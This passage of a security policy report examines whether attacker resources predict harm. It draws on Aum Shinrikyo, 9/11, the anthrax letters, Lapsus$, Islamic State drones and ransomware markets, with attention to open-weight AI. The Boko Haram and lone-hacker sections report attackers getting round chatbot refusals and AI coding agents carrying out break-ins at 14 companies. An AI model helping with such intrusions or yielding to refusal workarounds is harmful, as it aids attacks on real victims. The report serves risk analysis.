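Part of the contrast comes from comparing a whole programme with a single operation. Aum's $69 million includes a factory that never worked properly, while the $900,000 for the 9/11 plot leaves out the organisation behind the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission cited a CIA estimate that al Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before the attacks. Adjusted for inflation, two years of that spending exceeds the cost of Aum's sarin programme, though nearly all of it paid for other activities. A planner would have put al Qaeda in the same funding tier as Aum if grading the whole organisation, but not if grading the plot alone.

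### Aum's money and scientists

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga school run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, when it controlled about two dozen properties there and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Full-time members had to give the cult everything they owned.

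The fullest account of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes is by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Several of the leaders they describe had scientific training. Hideo Murai, who ran the cult's science and technology section, had studied astrophysics and done research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological programme, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor who had worked in a hospital for about a year.

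In 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and none of them won a seat. Asahara then told followers that the public was not worth saving and ordered senior members to obtain a biological agent.

Danzig and colleagues held 25 interviews between 2008 and 2012 with six members of the cult, some of whom were on death row. Twenty of the interviews were with Nakagawa or Tsuchiya. Prison interviews lasted at most an hour, and the interviewers could not record them. Endo, who ran the biological programme, did not talk to them, so the account of its failure comes mostly from his colleagues, at least one of whom thought little of his work. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, so Bleek's account is not independent confirmation.

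### Failure with biology, partial success with chemistry

In 1990 the cult produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Members sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, not even a member who slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned. The cult later turned to anthrax and again harmed no one. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a harmful strain of either organism, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it even if it had.

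The sarin programme got further. Tsuchiya made sarin in a laboratory, and Asahara wanted a factory that could produce two tonnes a day. Hurried construction led to leaks, and a serious accident followed in July 1994. The factory shut down that December without having produced sarin on an industrial scale. The cult carried out its attacks with what it could make in laboratories.

Even that amount could have killed many more people in Tokyo. A few months before the subway attack, the cult destroyed its purer sarin because it feared discovery. When a police raid seemed imminent in March 1995, members rushed to make another batch, which was about half as strong as the one used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues think the attack would have been considerably deadlier if the cult had used the purer sarin or spread the weaker batch more effectively.

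The number of injured depends on the definition. Japan's Ministry of Justice puts it at more than 5,800 in Tokyo, counting people who received benefit payments as victims. Danzig and colleagues give 6,252, but estimate that only a few hundred suffered severe physical injury. Some survivors had lasting problems with memory and movement. The attack killed 13 people and injured many more by any of these counts, but it did far less harm than Asahara wanted.

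Danzig and colleagues attribute the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programmes partly to tacit knowledge. A trained chemist could learn much of what the cult needed from published literature, whereas a biologist needed practice with the particular organism. At the launch of the first edition, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Chemists could also check their product more easily, while the biological team never knew for certain what it had made.

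Endo's training was in viruses, but the programme used bacteria. That makes Endo a fairly good historical example of a sub-expert, strong on theory but short of practice. A model might have answered many of Endo's questions, but it could not have given Endo hands-on experience.

### How the cult wasted its resources

Secrecy limited whom the cult could use. A company or government that needs a bacteriologist can advertise for one, but Aum's leaders chose from followers they already trusted. They tried to recruit an experienced chemical engineer in Russia and failed. They also preferred to build equipment rather than buy it, although Nakagawa recalled that money was plentiful. Much of what they built worked badly. The cult's wealth was therefore a poor guide to its capability, because what it lacked most was expertise, which was hard to buy discreetly.

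Secrecy also made it hard for the cult to learn from its failed attacks. Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria, but the cult could not ask an outside specialist who was right.

The cult's hierarchy made its technical problems worse. Endo held a senior position largely because of religious standing and success at raising money, and kept control of the biological programme despite its failures. Tsuchiya, a chemist, had little authority. In April 1994 Tsuchiya objected to a production method that Nakagawa had devised, but Murai scolded Tsuchiya severely and the cult kept using the method. This account comes from Tsuchiya, who had reason to blame others for the failed chemical plant, but it fits what Danzig and colleagues heard about the hierarchy in general.

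Members had good reason not to object. After Nakagawa helped murder a lawyer and his family in 1989 and became depressed, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month, with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. The cult killed some of those who tried to leave. The same obedience let Asahara start weapons programmes quickly and direct money and labour to them, although the hierarchy then made the programmes harder to carry out.

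The police disrupted Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work without knowing much about it. In 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. In 1993 a foul smell from an attempted anthrax attack brought officers to one of its buildings. They took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure severely disrupted the cult's work but did not deter it. Long projects are more exposed to such interruptions. As a rule of thumb, they think a bomb-maker needs days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years.

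Analysts disagree about how reassuring Aum's failure with biological weapons is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, treats failure by such a rich and motivated group as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is very demanding. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often claim, but attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept. Aum's sarin programme offers a rough comparison. It had the same leaders, secrecy and impatience but still produced a working weapon, which suggests that the biological work was harder. But the cult also had a better chemist than biologist, so this one case cannot separate the difficulty of the task from the group's incompetence.

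Danzig and colleagues stress the cult's persistence. It stopped and resumed its programmes several times, redesigned failed equipment and moved from biological to chemical agents. Nakagawa, a participant, believed that the cult would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. His guess about an abandoned factory is weak evidence, but the death toll was clearly low partly because of when the programme ended.

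A downloadable AI model would have eased some of these problems. The cult could have run it on its own computers and used it to get a second opinion on a failed experiment without any outsider learning of the plan, whereas using a hosted model would have left a record with the developer. But a model would not have made Asahara more patient, and the cult already had a competent chemist whose advice it overruled.

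### September 11 and the choice of simple means

The September 11 hijackers used knives to take over airliners, and the four who flew the planes had learned at ordinary flight schools. Most of the plot's money went on travel, living costs and flying lessons. Because the hijackers did not have to develop a weapon, they avoided the technical problems that Aum's scientists spent years on.

A capability scale grades what attackers have, not how they choose to use it, so two groups with identical grades can choose plans that differ enormously in difficulty. Asahara's preference for exotic weapons was an expensive choice about how to use the cult's resources. The cult also bought land in Australia to look for uranium and sent members to study the inventor Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines.

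The September 11 attacks relied on surprise, since crews and passengers at the time expected hijackers to land and bargain. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone that the other planes had been crashed and fought back, and their plane crashed in a field. Airlines have since strengthened cockpit doors. The same 19 people with the same money would probably achieve much less today, so the death toll was partly due to a gap in the defences of 2001.

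A new model would also have added little to this plot, which required volunteers willing to die, visas, flying lessons and secrecy. It might have helped with some of the planning, but probably would not have changed the number of deaths much.

### The anthrax letters and insider access

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek counts this attack and Aum's programme as the only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon.

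In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's laboratory for infectious diseases in Maryland, had acted alone in sending the anthrax letters. Ivins had died by suicide that July, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court heard the case. The FBI relied partly on a genetic link between the spores in the letters and a flask in Ivins's care, and partly on ordinary detective work, such as checking records of his late hours in the laboratory.

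A National Academies committee reviewed the science in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the link to the flask but less conclusive than the Justice Department had stated. It also found that science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that there was no scientific basis for accurately estimating the time or skill needed to prepare them. The time could have been a few days or several months. The committee did not assess the detective work or whether Ivins was guilty.

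If the FBI is right, the attacker was an established anthrax researcher who had almost everything that Aum lacked: dangerous material, suitable equipment, years of practice and a legitimate reason to be in the laboratory. A planner who sorted attackers only by money and number of people would have put this one at the bottom, because neither measure would have captured these advantages. The RAND, Sandia and James Zhang scales capture some of them, since each takes account of access in some way.

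If the FBI's attribution is wrong, the case is much weaker evidence about expertise, because nobody knows who prepared the spores or with what help. Planners often cite the letters as proof of what one expert can do, which relies on the attribution being correct.

The letters are also a poor measure of the most harm such an attacker could do. Some told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Aum clearly wanted mass deaths, so the letters' five deaths and Aum's 20 are not a fair comparison of the two attackers' capabilities.

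### Lapsus$ and well-defended companies

Lapsus$ was a loosely organised group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who broke into large companies in 2021 and 2022 for money, notoriety or amusement. Its victims included Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, found in 2023 that the group had mostly used cheap, well-known techniques. Its members deceived staff, got around login checks and sometimes paid insiders for access.

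The age and spending of Lapsus$'s members would suggest OC1 or OC2 on RAND's scale, but the group's list of victims would suggest at least OC3. RAND treats bribing staff as infeasible for OC1 and OC2, yet Lapsus$, which had teenage members, bought help from insiders. This is consistent with RAND's score, because "infeasible" still allows up to a 20% chance of success and Lapsus$ tried many organisations. A group that does not care which company it breaks into can keep offering bribes until an employee accepts.

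Some attempts failed. The Board found that organisations with several mature layers of defence resisted best, which gives some support to matching protection to attacker capability tiers.

The Board's reasoning also resembled the logic of a tier scale. It asked how companies could expect to withstand criminal syndicates and states if a loose group with juvenile members could get into well-funded companies. That is a sensible inference for a defender, since stronger attackers can use the simple methods too. The reverse does not follow, because a company that is secure against the technical attacks of a well-funded group may still be breached by someone who telephones the help desk.

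The harm is hard to compare with that in the other cases. A British court heard that one victim, Rockstar Games, spent $5 million recovering from an attack by a teenager linked to the group, but there is no reliable total for all the victims. The group acted partly for publicity, while a state stealing the same files would have tried to hide the theft, so the attacks may look larger next to espionage than they were.

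### Management and luck on a capability scale

Capability scales measure management quality even less well than they measure insider access. James Zhang's scheme grades organisational capacity by size and structure, and treats central command and formal hierarchy as advantages that help a group recover from failure. Aum had about 100 members working on one factory, a strict chain of command and departments modelled on government ministries, so it would rate near or at the top. In practice, its hierarchy protected a failing programme and silenced the chemist. Zhang says no single attribute should determine a group's profile, but Aum would also rate highly on several others, including money, infrastructure and time.

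Judging an attacker's management in advance would be hard. Danzig and colleagues point out that an observer who knew only of Aum's uranium scheme would have thought the cult strange but harmless, while one who saw only the chemical work would have thought it formidable. An observer of the biological work would have judged it somewhere in between. The judgment would also have depended on the year, because the cult gave up biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and then returned to them.

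A single outcome is a weak guide to an attacker's capability because luck affects the result. If an attacker has a 10% chance of killing 3,000 people and a 90% chance of killing nobody, the expected toll is 300, but the actual toll will be either 3,000 or zero. If Aum had kept its purer sarin for a few more months, planners might now use the group as the standard example of resources predicting harm.

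### The statistical case for tiers

The best evidence for tiers comes from comparing many groups. The political scientists Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) studied 395 terrorist organisations active between 1998 and 2005. Larger groups killed more people, as did those with more alliances, control of territory, or certain religious or ethnic ideologies. State sponsorship and a group's age made no clear difference. Only 68 of the 395 groups killed ten or more people in those years, and only 28 killed more than 100.

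This supports ranking groups by size and connections, on average, but it does not show that each extra member makes an attack deadlier. Asal and Rethemeyer counted the total deaths each group caused, so a large group may rank higher because it attacks more often. A group may also be large and well connected partly because its deadly attacks attracted recruits and allies. The study covered only organisations, so it cannot show how lone attackers compare with them.

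The finding is compatible with the surprising cases. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) notes that Aum remained the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers long after its attacks. People remember cases like this because they are unusual, and tables that include September 11 rarely list the many small groups that accomplished nothing.

A list of famous attacks can be misleading. Suppose there are 100 small groups, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and five large groups, each with a 20% chance. On average, the small groups will cause two disasters and the large groups one, even though each large group is ten times as likely to cause a disaster. A defender who can watch only one group should choose a large one, but a developer who publishes weights makes them available to all 105 groups, so the small groups' combined risk matters too.

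### A fair test of whether resources predict harm

A fair test would start from a list of everyone who tried to cause serious harm, including those who failed, gave up or were stopped by police. Such a list is hard to compile because failures leave few traces. Aum's 1990 biological attacks went unnoticed at the time, and outsiders know about them only because the cult's later actions led to arrests. A less conspicuous group that failed in the same way might never appear in a database. Leaving such groups out would make biological attacks look easier than they are.

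Researchers would also have to agree on what an attempt is. Nakagawa told Danzig that the 1990 sprayings could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as no attack because the liquid contained no working toxin. Nakagawa's list of Aum's chemical attacks has 12 entries, two of which caused mass casualties. The share of all Aum's attacks that caused mass casualties could range from one in six to less than one in 25, depending on how one counts the biological attempts.

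Researchers would also have to record the resources an attacker had before the attack, because anyone who grades capability after seeing the damage will rate the more damaging attackers as more capable. They would have to decide whether to count the resources of the operation or of the organisation behind it, and apply that rule to every case. They would need to record money, skill, access and staff separately, so that they could test which of them predicts harm and whether a single capability tier predicts it any better.

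The measure of harm should account for what the attacker wanted. A gang that steals data may succeed completely without killing anyone, while Aum killed 20 people and fell far short of its aim. Deaths, financial losses and success at the attacker's own goal could each rank attackers differently, and a tier scale might predict one well and the others badly.

The relationship between attackers' resources and the harm they cause may be changing. Every attacker in the table acted before capable AI models were widely available, when attackers usually had to get advice on a difficult technical problem from another person. A new dataset would need to record whether each attacker used a model, which one, and whether it ran privately or on a developer's servers.

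## How armed groups and criminals adopt new technology

A tool that anyone can buy or download makes an attacker more capable only once the attacker decides to use it, learns how, and fits it into a plan. In 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, turned hobby drones into a fleet of small bombers. Many other armed groups could have bought the same drones, but few used them on that scale. Research on terrorist innovation tries to explain such differences. It is relevant to open weights because publishing a model gives every group access to the file, but not the will or the organisation to use it.

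### Four accounts of terrorist innovation

Brian Jackson, a RAND researcher, drew on studies of business for a 2001 article on how terrorist groups acquire technology. A company gets little from a new machine until its staff can run it well, and Jackson argued that much the same is true of a terrorist group with a new weapon. The group needs tacit knowledge as well as written instructions, and it can lose that knowledge. Broekaert and Clarke report in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs grew deadlier through trial and error, then became less effective towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers who made them had died.

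Adam Dolnik's *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007) examines why most groups stay with familiar methods. Guns and bombs usually serve their purpose, while a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose a group's members to the police. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Aum Shinrikyo's interest in exotic weapons was unusual. When terrorists do adopt something new, they tend to choose cheap, reliable technology that is easy to adapt, according to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA made heavy use of a Swiss timer designed to remind motorists about parking meters.

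In *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (2007), Kim Cragin and colleagues at RAND studied how armed groups learn from one another. One of their cases was the contact between the Provisional IRA and the Colombian guerrillas of FARC. A visiting instructor can pass on skills that a manual leaves out, which spares the group being taught some trial and error.

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, published in 2010, explains the spread of a military innovation by its financial cost and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Expensive innovations that need little reorganisation spread mainly to rich organisations, while cheap ones that need a lot spread to organisations flexible enough to change, even if they are poor. Horowitz tested the theory on suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to recruit and prepare people to die in the attack. The Provisional IRA and the Basque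 group ETA could easily have afforded it, but both had long-established ways of working and neither adopted it. Links to other groups also mattered, as Cragin and colleagues would expect.

Horowitz's theory predicts that some uses of AI will spread more widely than others. Asking a chatbot for advice costs almost nothing and requires hardly any change in how a group works, so many groups should do it. Running a large model privately takes more money, and building operations around it takes trained people and new routines, so fewer groups should manage it.

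### The Islamic State's drones

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) is the fullest study of the group's drone programme. The group bought small commercial drones with four rotors and added cheap parts that let them drop small munitions. This modification was simple, but it was harder to get enough drones and use them every day across two countries.

Two Bangladeshi brothers supplied some of the Islamic State's equipment through front companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Between October 2014 and August 2015 they bought drone, rocket and counter-surveillance parts from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada. One brother used invented Western names and had some orders sent to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from territory the Islamic State held. On one day in March 2015 he placed the same order 12 times with one company, for a total of more than $16,000.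 Investigators believe these early parts went into a project to counter American drones. The network seems to have switched to buying complete commercial drones later.

Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, used nine drones found in the field to identify seven sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. None of them is among the brothers' known suppliers. The armed group therefore used at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and probably several separate networks of buyers.

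The Islamic State's drone programme produced a lot of paperwork. Iraqi forces found some of it in Mosul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes a set of 21 internal documents. One four-page form had pre-flight and post-flight checklists, space for comments, and boxes for the type of mission. Fighters were filling in these forms in 2015, when the listed mission types already included bombing.

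| Date | Stage of the programme |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | The brothers make their first known purchases of drone parts |
| 2015 | Fighters record drone missions on standard forms |
| October 2016 | A bomb hidden in a drone kills two Kurdish soldiers, the group's first known drone deaths |
| January 2017 | A propaganda video shows drones dropping munitions |
| Spring 2017 | Attacks peak at between 60 and more than 100 a month |
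| September 2017 | Observers report only seven drone sightings in the month |

The group took about six months to get from the first deaths to routine use, after one to two years of preparation. Broekaert and Clarke describe a similar pattern for armed groups in general: flawed experiments, gradual improvement, a sharp rise in effective use, and then a contest with security forces trying to stop it.

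At the peak, an American general counted 70 drones over 24 hours and 12 overhead at one moment, when the troops below could respond only with small arms. Military officials believed the drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people. A surgeon in Mosul estimated that one hospital was treating at least ten people a day injured by drones. The death toll was small for a drone programme of this size, but the United States started a $700 million crash effort to find countermeasures.

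The decline had several causes. American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders responsible for the drones. The group lost Mosul, and its enemies learned to watch for drones. Arrests were less decisive. An air strike killed one of the brothers in December 2015 and police closed in on their companies, but the other kept sending equipment from Spain until his arrest in September 2017.

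The drone maker DJI also programmed no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria and sharply limited the range of drones whose owners did not register online. Rassler doubts that these measures were foolproof, and they could not affect drones that the group built itself. Even so, DJI had more control over a drone it had already sold than a developer has over published weights.

Horowitz's theory fits this case best. Al-Qaeda, the Afghan Taliban and FARC had all acquired or tried to use drones too, so neither price nor access explains why the Islamic State got so much further. It had territory, captured factories, stocks of munitions, and a central authority that already produced rockets and mortars to standard designs. Adding a drone fleet therefore required little reorganisation, far less than an underground cell would have needed. Jackson's account explains the pilot training and the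 written records of each flight. The programme is also less of an exception to Dolnik's rule than it first appears, because the group combined shop-bought machines with ordinary munitions.

Exchange between groups explains what followed the programme better than it explains how the programme began. Iraqi forces copied the technique, and in October 2017 Mexican police arrested four men who had a drone rigged with explosives. Nobody has shown that anyone taught the four men, who could have learned from the many pictures online. A single armed drone is evidently much easier to copy than a fleet.

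One case cannot settle the argument, particularly since the Islamic State had an unusually strong motive to adopt new technology. It was defending cities against enemies with air forces and had no air force of its own.

The slow start may also not predict how quickly a group would adopt each new AI model. Once the Islamic State had pilots, workshops and forms, it could use a drone from any seller. A group that has learned to work with one model can probably switch to a better one within days of its release.

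### Renting skill on criminal markets

Criminals who attack computers can often pay for skills instead of learning them. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A specialist team may write the software and run the payment site, then let customers use both in return for a share of the ransom. Other specialists, known as access brokers, sell ways into networks they have already broken into. In 2024 American prosecutors alleged that the developer of LockBit, a ransomware service, took 20% of each ransom and left 80% to the customers who carried out the attacks. The prosecutors also alleged that LockBit had more than 2,500 victims and that the ransoms totaled at least $500 million.

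Suppose a team spends $1 million, the full budget of an OC3 operation on RAND's scale, to develop a tool, then rents it to 200 customers for $5,000 each. The team recovers its costs, and every customer stays within the $10,000 budget of OC2. A planner who looked only at the customers' money and training would underestimate what they can do. But the tool gives them only part of an OC3 group's ability, since they still have to choose victims, collect the money and avoid arrest.

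This works because a program can carry out a task that its user does not understand. In Jackson's terms, the customer benefits from the developer's tacit knowledge without acquiring it. Laboratory skill is much harder to rent this way. Terrorists also risk more by dealing with strangers, any of whom could be an informer.

An open model with strong cyber abilities could provide some of the expertise that criminals already rent. Police can arrest the people who run a criminal service or seize its servers, and the sellers can turn customers away, but none of this works against a downloaded model. The marginal risk of such a model depends partly on what criminals can already rent. An established criminal may gain mainly privacy and a lower price, but a newcomer whom no seller trusts could gain much more. According to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, cybercriminals'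 adoption of AI had not significantly disrupted the existing criminal economy as of May 2026.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence on an armed group's use of AI comes from 57 interviews by Antonia Juelich at Cambridge with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the findings. Both main factions used chatbots to identify captured equipment, fix problems with weapons and explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. One said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20 fighters instead of 200.

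Both factions reportedly set up specialist units that queried the models, passed the answers to commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. Horowitz's theory is about this kind of organisational change, and having a unit means the skill does not depend on any one member. Foreign jihadists also came to train selected commanders, as Cragin and colleagues' work would suggest. Members of the faction aligned with the Islamic State described repeated visits between 2023 and 2025, including a session for about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. When a model refused a request, trained users tried to get round the refusal, asked their trainers for help or changed accounts.

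Practice can still matter when an armed group gets advice from AI. AI Incident Database's *ISWAP Reportedly Used AI Guidance to Breach Nigerian Military Base Defenses* (2026) describes an assault in which fighters on motorcycles failed to cross a base's defensive trenches. Commanders reportedly asked a chatbot how to adapt motorcycle-jumping techniques to get across. Eighteen fighters reportedly died practising the jump and eight mastered it, and fighters crossed the trenches in a later assault. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy, but in this case the group apparently still needed trial and error after getting the AI's advice. A Nigerian press report from November 2024 describes what was probably the same successful assault, but does not mention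 AI.

These accounts are good evidence that the group used AI and organised itself to do so, but weaker evidence that AI made it more capable. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members spoke of more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but the foreign trainers may have taught them things besides AI. The attacks remained conventional, which fits Dolnik's account and supports the argument in Breaking Defense that AI companies should give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

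Armed groups that are enthusiastic about AI do not always use it competently. In June 2025, a magazine from the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine's suggested uses for chatbots included planning a modest-fashion business, and Broekaert and Clarke found its technical advice shallow.

### A lone hacker and 832 banned accounts

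In June 2026 the security researchers OALABS described an attacker with little apparent skill who had broken into 14 companies. The attacker had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two AI agents that can write and run code, on someone else's server. The server's owner noticed and saved the files, which gave OALABS more than 1,000 recorded sessions (*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*). In many of them the attacker typed only vague instructions, and Claude found exposed services, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. The attacker easily got past most of the agents' safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

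The case is strong evidence that a person low on a skill scale can now carry out real break-ins, but weaker evidence of how much harm such a person can do. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low-skill prompts in Claude and Codex* indicates that OALABS found clues to the attacker's identity but no sign that the attacker sold the access or extorted the victims. AI seems to have helped this attacker much more with breaking in than with making money or staying hidden. An access broker could have supplied a buyer, so AI and criminal markets together may help a novice more than either does alone.

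*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

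The number of dangerous attackers may not have risen by the same proportion. Anthropic included only accounts it had caught and knew enough about to analyse, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the change. The score also depends partly on what the model can contribute, so a more capable model might raise it even if attackers asked for the same things. But Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using Claude during live operations, not just to prepare for them.

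Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Whether an attacker used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network was a better guide. Only 54 attackers did this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The one attacker known to have scored 100 used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers. This attacker stood out for using software built around Claude Code that carried out most of a spying campaign by itself, while people made the main decisions. As with the Islamic State's drones, how the attacker organised the work around a widely available tool seems to have mattered more than the tool alone.

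### Mostly closed models so far

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hosted access.

| Case | Models and access | Main limit for a decision on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram | Several chatbots, through accounts and subscriptions | Does not show that the group could run a model itself |
| Lone hacker | Claude Code and Codex, both using closed models | The developers could still cut off access |
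| Anthropic's banned accounts | Claude, a closed model | Leaves out attackers who used only other models |
| Islamic State supporters online | Some locally run open models | Shows interest and experiments, but no known attack |

DeepSeek publishes its weights, but Boko Haram's reported use of accounts suggests that the group used DeepSeek's hosted service as well.

The closed-model cases support both sides of the argument about publishing weights. Open weights may add less than people fear if attackers already get so much help from hosted models. ASIS International cites tests in which AI models refused only 57% of prompts taken from real terrorism cases. But Boko Haram needed trainers, several accounts and repeated attempts to get round refusals, and a suitable open model would remove much of that work. Publication would probably add less for groups that have already learned to evade safeguards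 than for groups that haven't.

Armed groups and their supporters show early signs of interest in open models. In the Islamic State's main chat forum, Broekaert and Clarke found supporters who valued locally run models because no company could report their questions to the police. One supporter claimed to have generated "flawless" code. Researchers have suggested that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel may be using open models to modify drones, but Broekaert and Clarke consider the evidence insufficient. A small model run offline could be useful where internet access is poor, though small models are less capable than large ones.

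Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Juelich co-wrote, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a future major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong, so it is easier to test than most warnings. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state groups and individuals, and why policy has not kept pace. Both recent analyses address open models more directly than the Boko Haram and hacking cases do, but as forecasts and risk analysis, they are not evidence that attackers have adopted these models.

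Few open-model cases are known, but that is weak evidence that few exist. Anthropic could study 832 attackers because they used its servers, but private use of a downloaded model leaves no such record. Evidence of such use will have to come mainly from seized computers, captured documents and former members. Iraqi forces, for example, found the Islamic State's drone forms only after fighting their way into Mosul, more than a year after fighters had filled them in.

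## Counting attackers in each tier and their attempts

To estimate expected harm, analysts need to know how many attackers are in each tier and how often they try. Seized computers and captured documents can show that some attackers use open models, but they don't provide either number. Nobody keeps a register of attackers, so analysts work from court cases, criminals' leaked records, surveys of victims, lists of past incidents and expert judgement.

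### SaferAI's count of ransomware groups

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI and a group of outside specialists published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one of the most detailed public efforts to estimate the number of attackers and their attempts. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from an OC1 amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to an OC5 state unit stealing missile and aircraft designs. For each, they estimated the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, then estimated how AI would change each number.

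The paper sets out one baseline in full, for OC3 groups that steal and encrypt the data of companies with 75 to 250 employees and demand a ransom. Each "actor" is an "affiliate", a group of about ten people who rent their software from a ransomware service. The researchers started with all affiliates and removed those that did not fit the scenario.

| Affiliates counted | Assumption | Number left |
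|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | Three large services with 150 each, five smaller ones with 50 each | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | Roughly a third | 200 |
| Those that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Those that both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Those that get in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

Some of these inputs are based on evidence. LockBit, for example, had about 190 affiliates before police disrupted it. Others are guesses, such as the share of affiliates that are ten-person groups. Published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft range from 30% to 96%, and using 90% instead of 40% would more than double the final count. The researchers estimated 1 to 40 groups.

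The same calculation gives a rough count for a lower tier, OC2, where the researchers place the other 500 affiliates, which are groups of one or two people. These groups make up 71% of the affiliates but only about a third of the roughly 3,000 people involved, so which tier is larger depends on whether one counts groups or people.

The paper gives no comparable count for OC1, but it cites two cases of invoice fraud as examples. One man diverted $470,000, and a couple in California took $2.8 million. SaferAI puts the average damage from a successful ransomware attack in its OC3 scenario at about $0.8 million, so a successful amateur can cost a victim more than a syndicate does. However, cases that reach court are probably larger than most.

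### How often a group attacks

Data on failed ransomware attacks is scarce, so SaferAI estimated the number of attempts in three indirect ways.

| Basis | Reasoning | Attempts per group per year |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Six members spend about five person-days on each attempt, and the result is halved for inefficiency | 150 |
| Past successes | Each of ten people has three or four successes a year, and 10% of attempts succeed | 350 |
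| Income | The group needs 12 paid ransoms a year, 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of victims pay | 400 |

The researchers settled on 200 attempts, with a range of 75 to 500, and gave most weight to working time. The three methods agree less than they seem to. The last two assume a 10% success rate, but the researchers later estimated 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, each between 50% and 90%. At that rate, the last two methods give about 550 and 625 attempts, both above the range.

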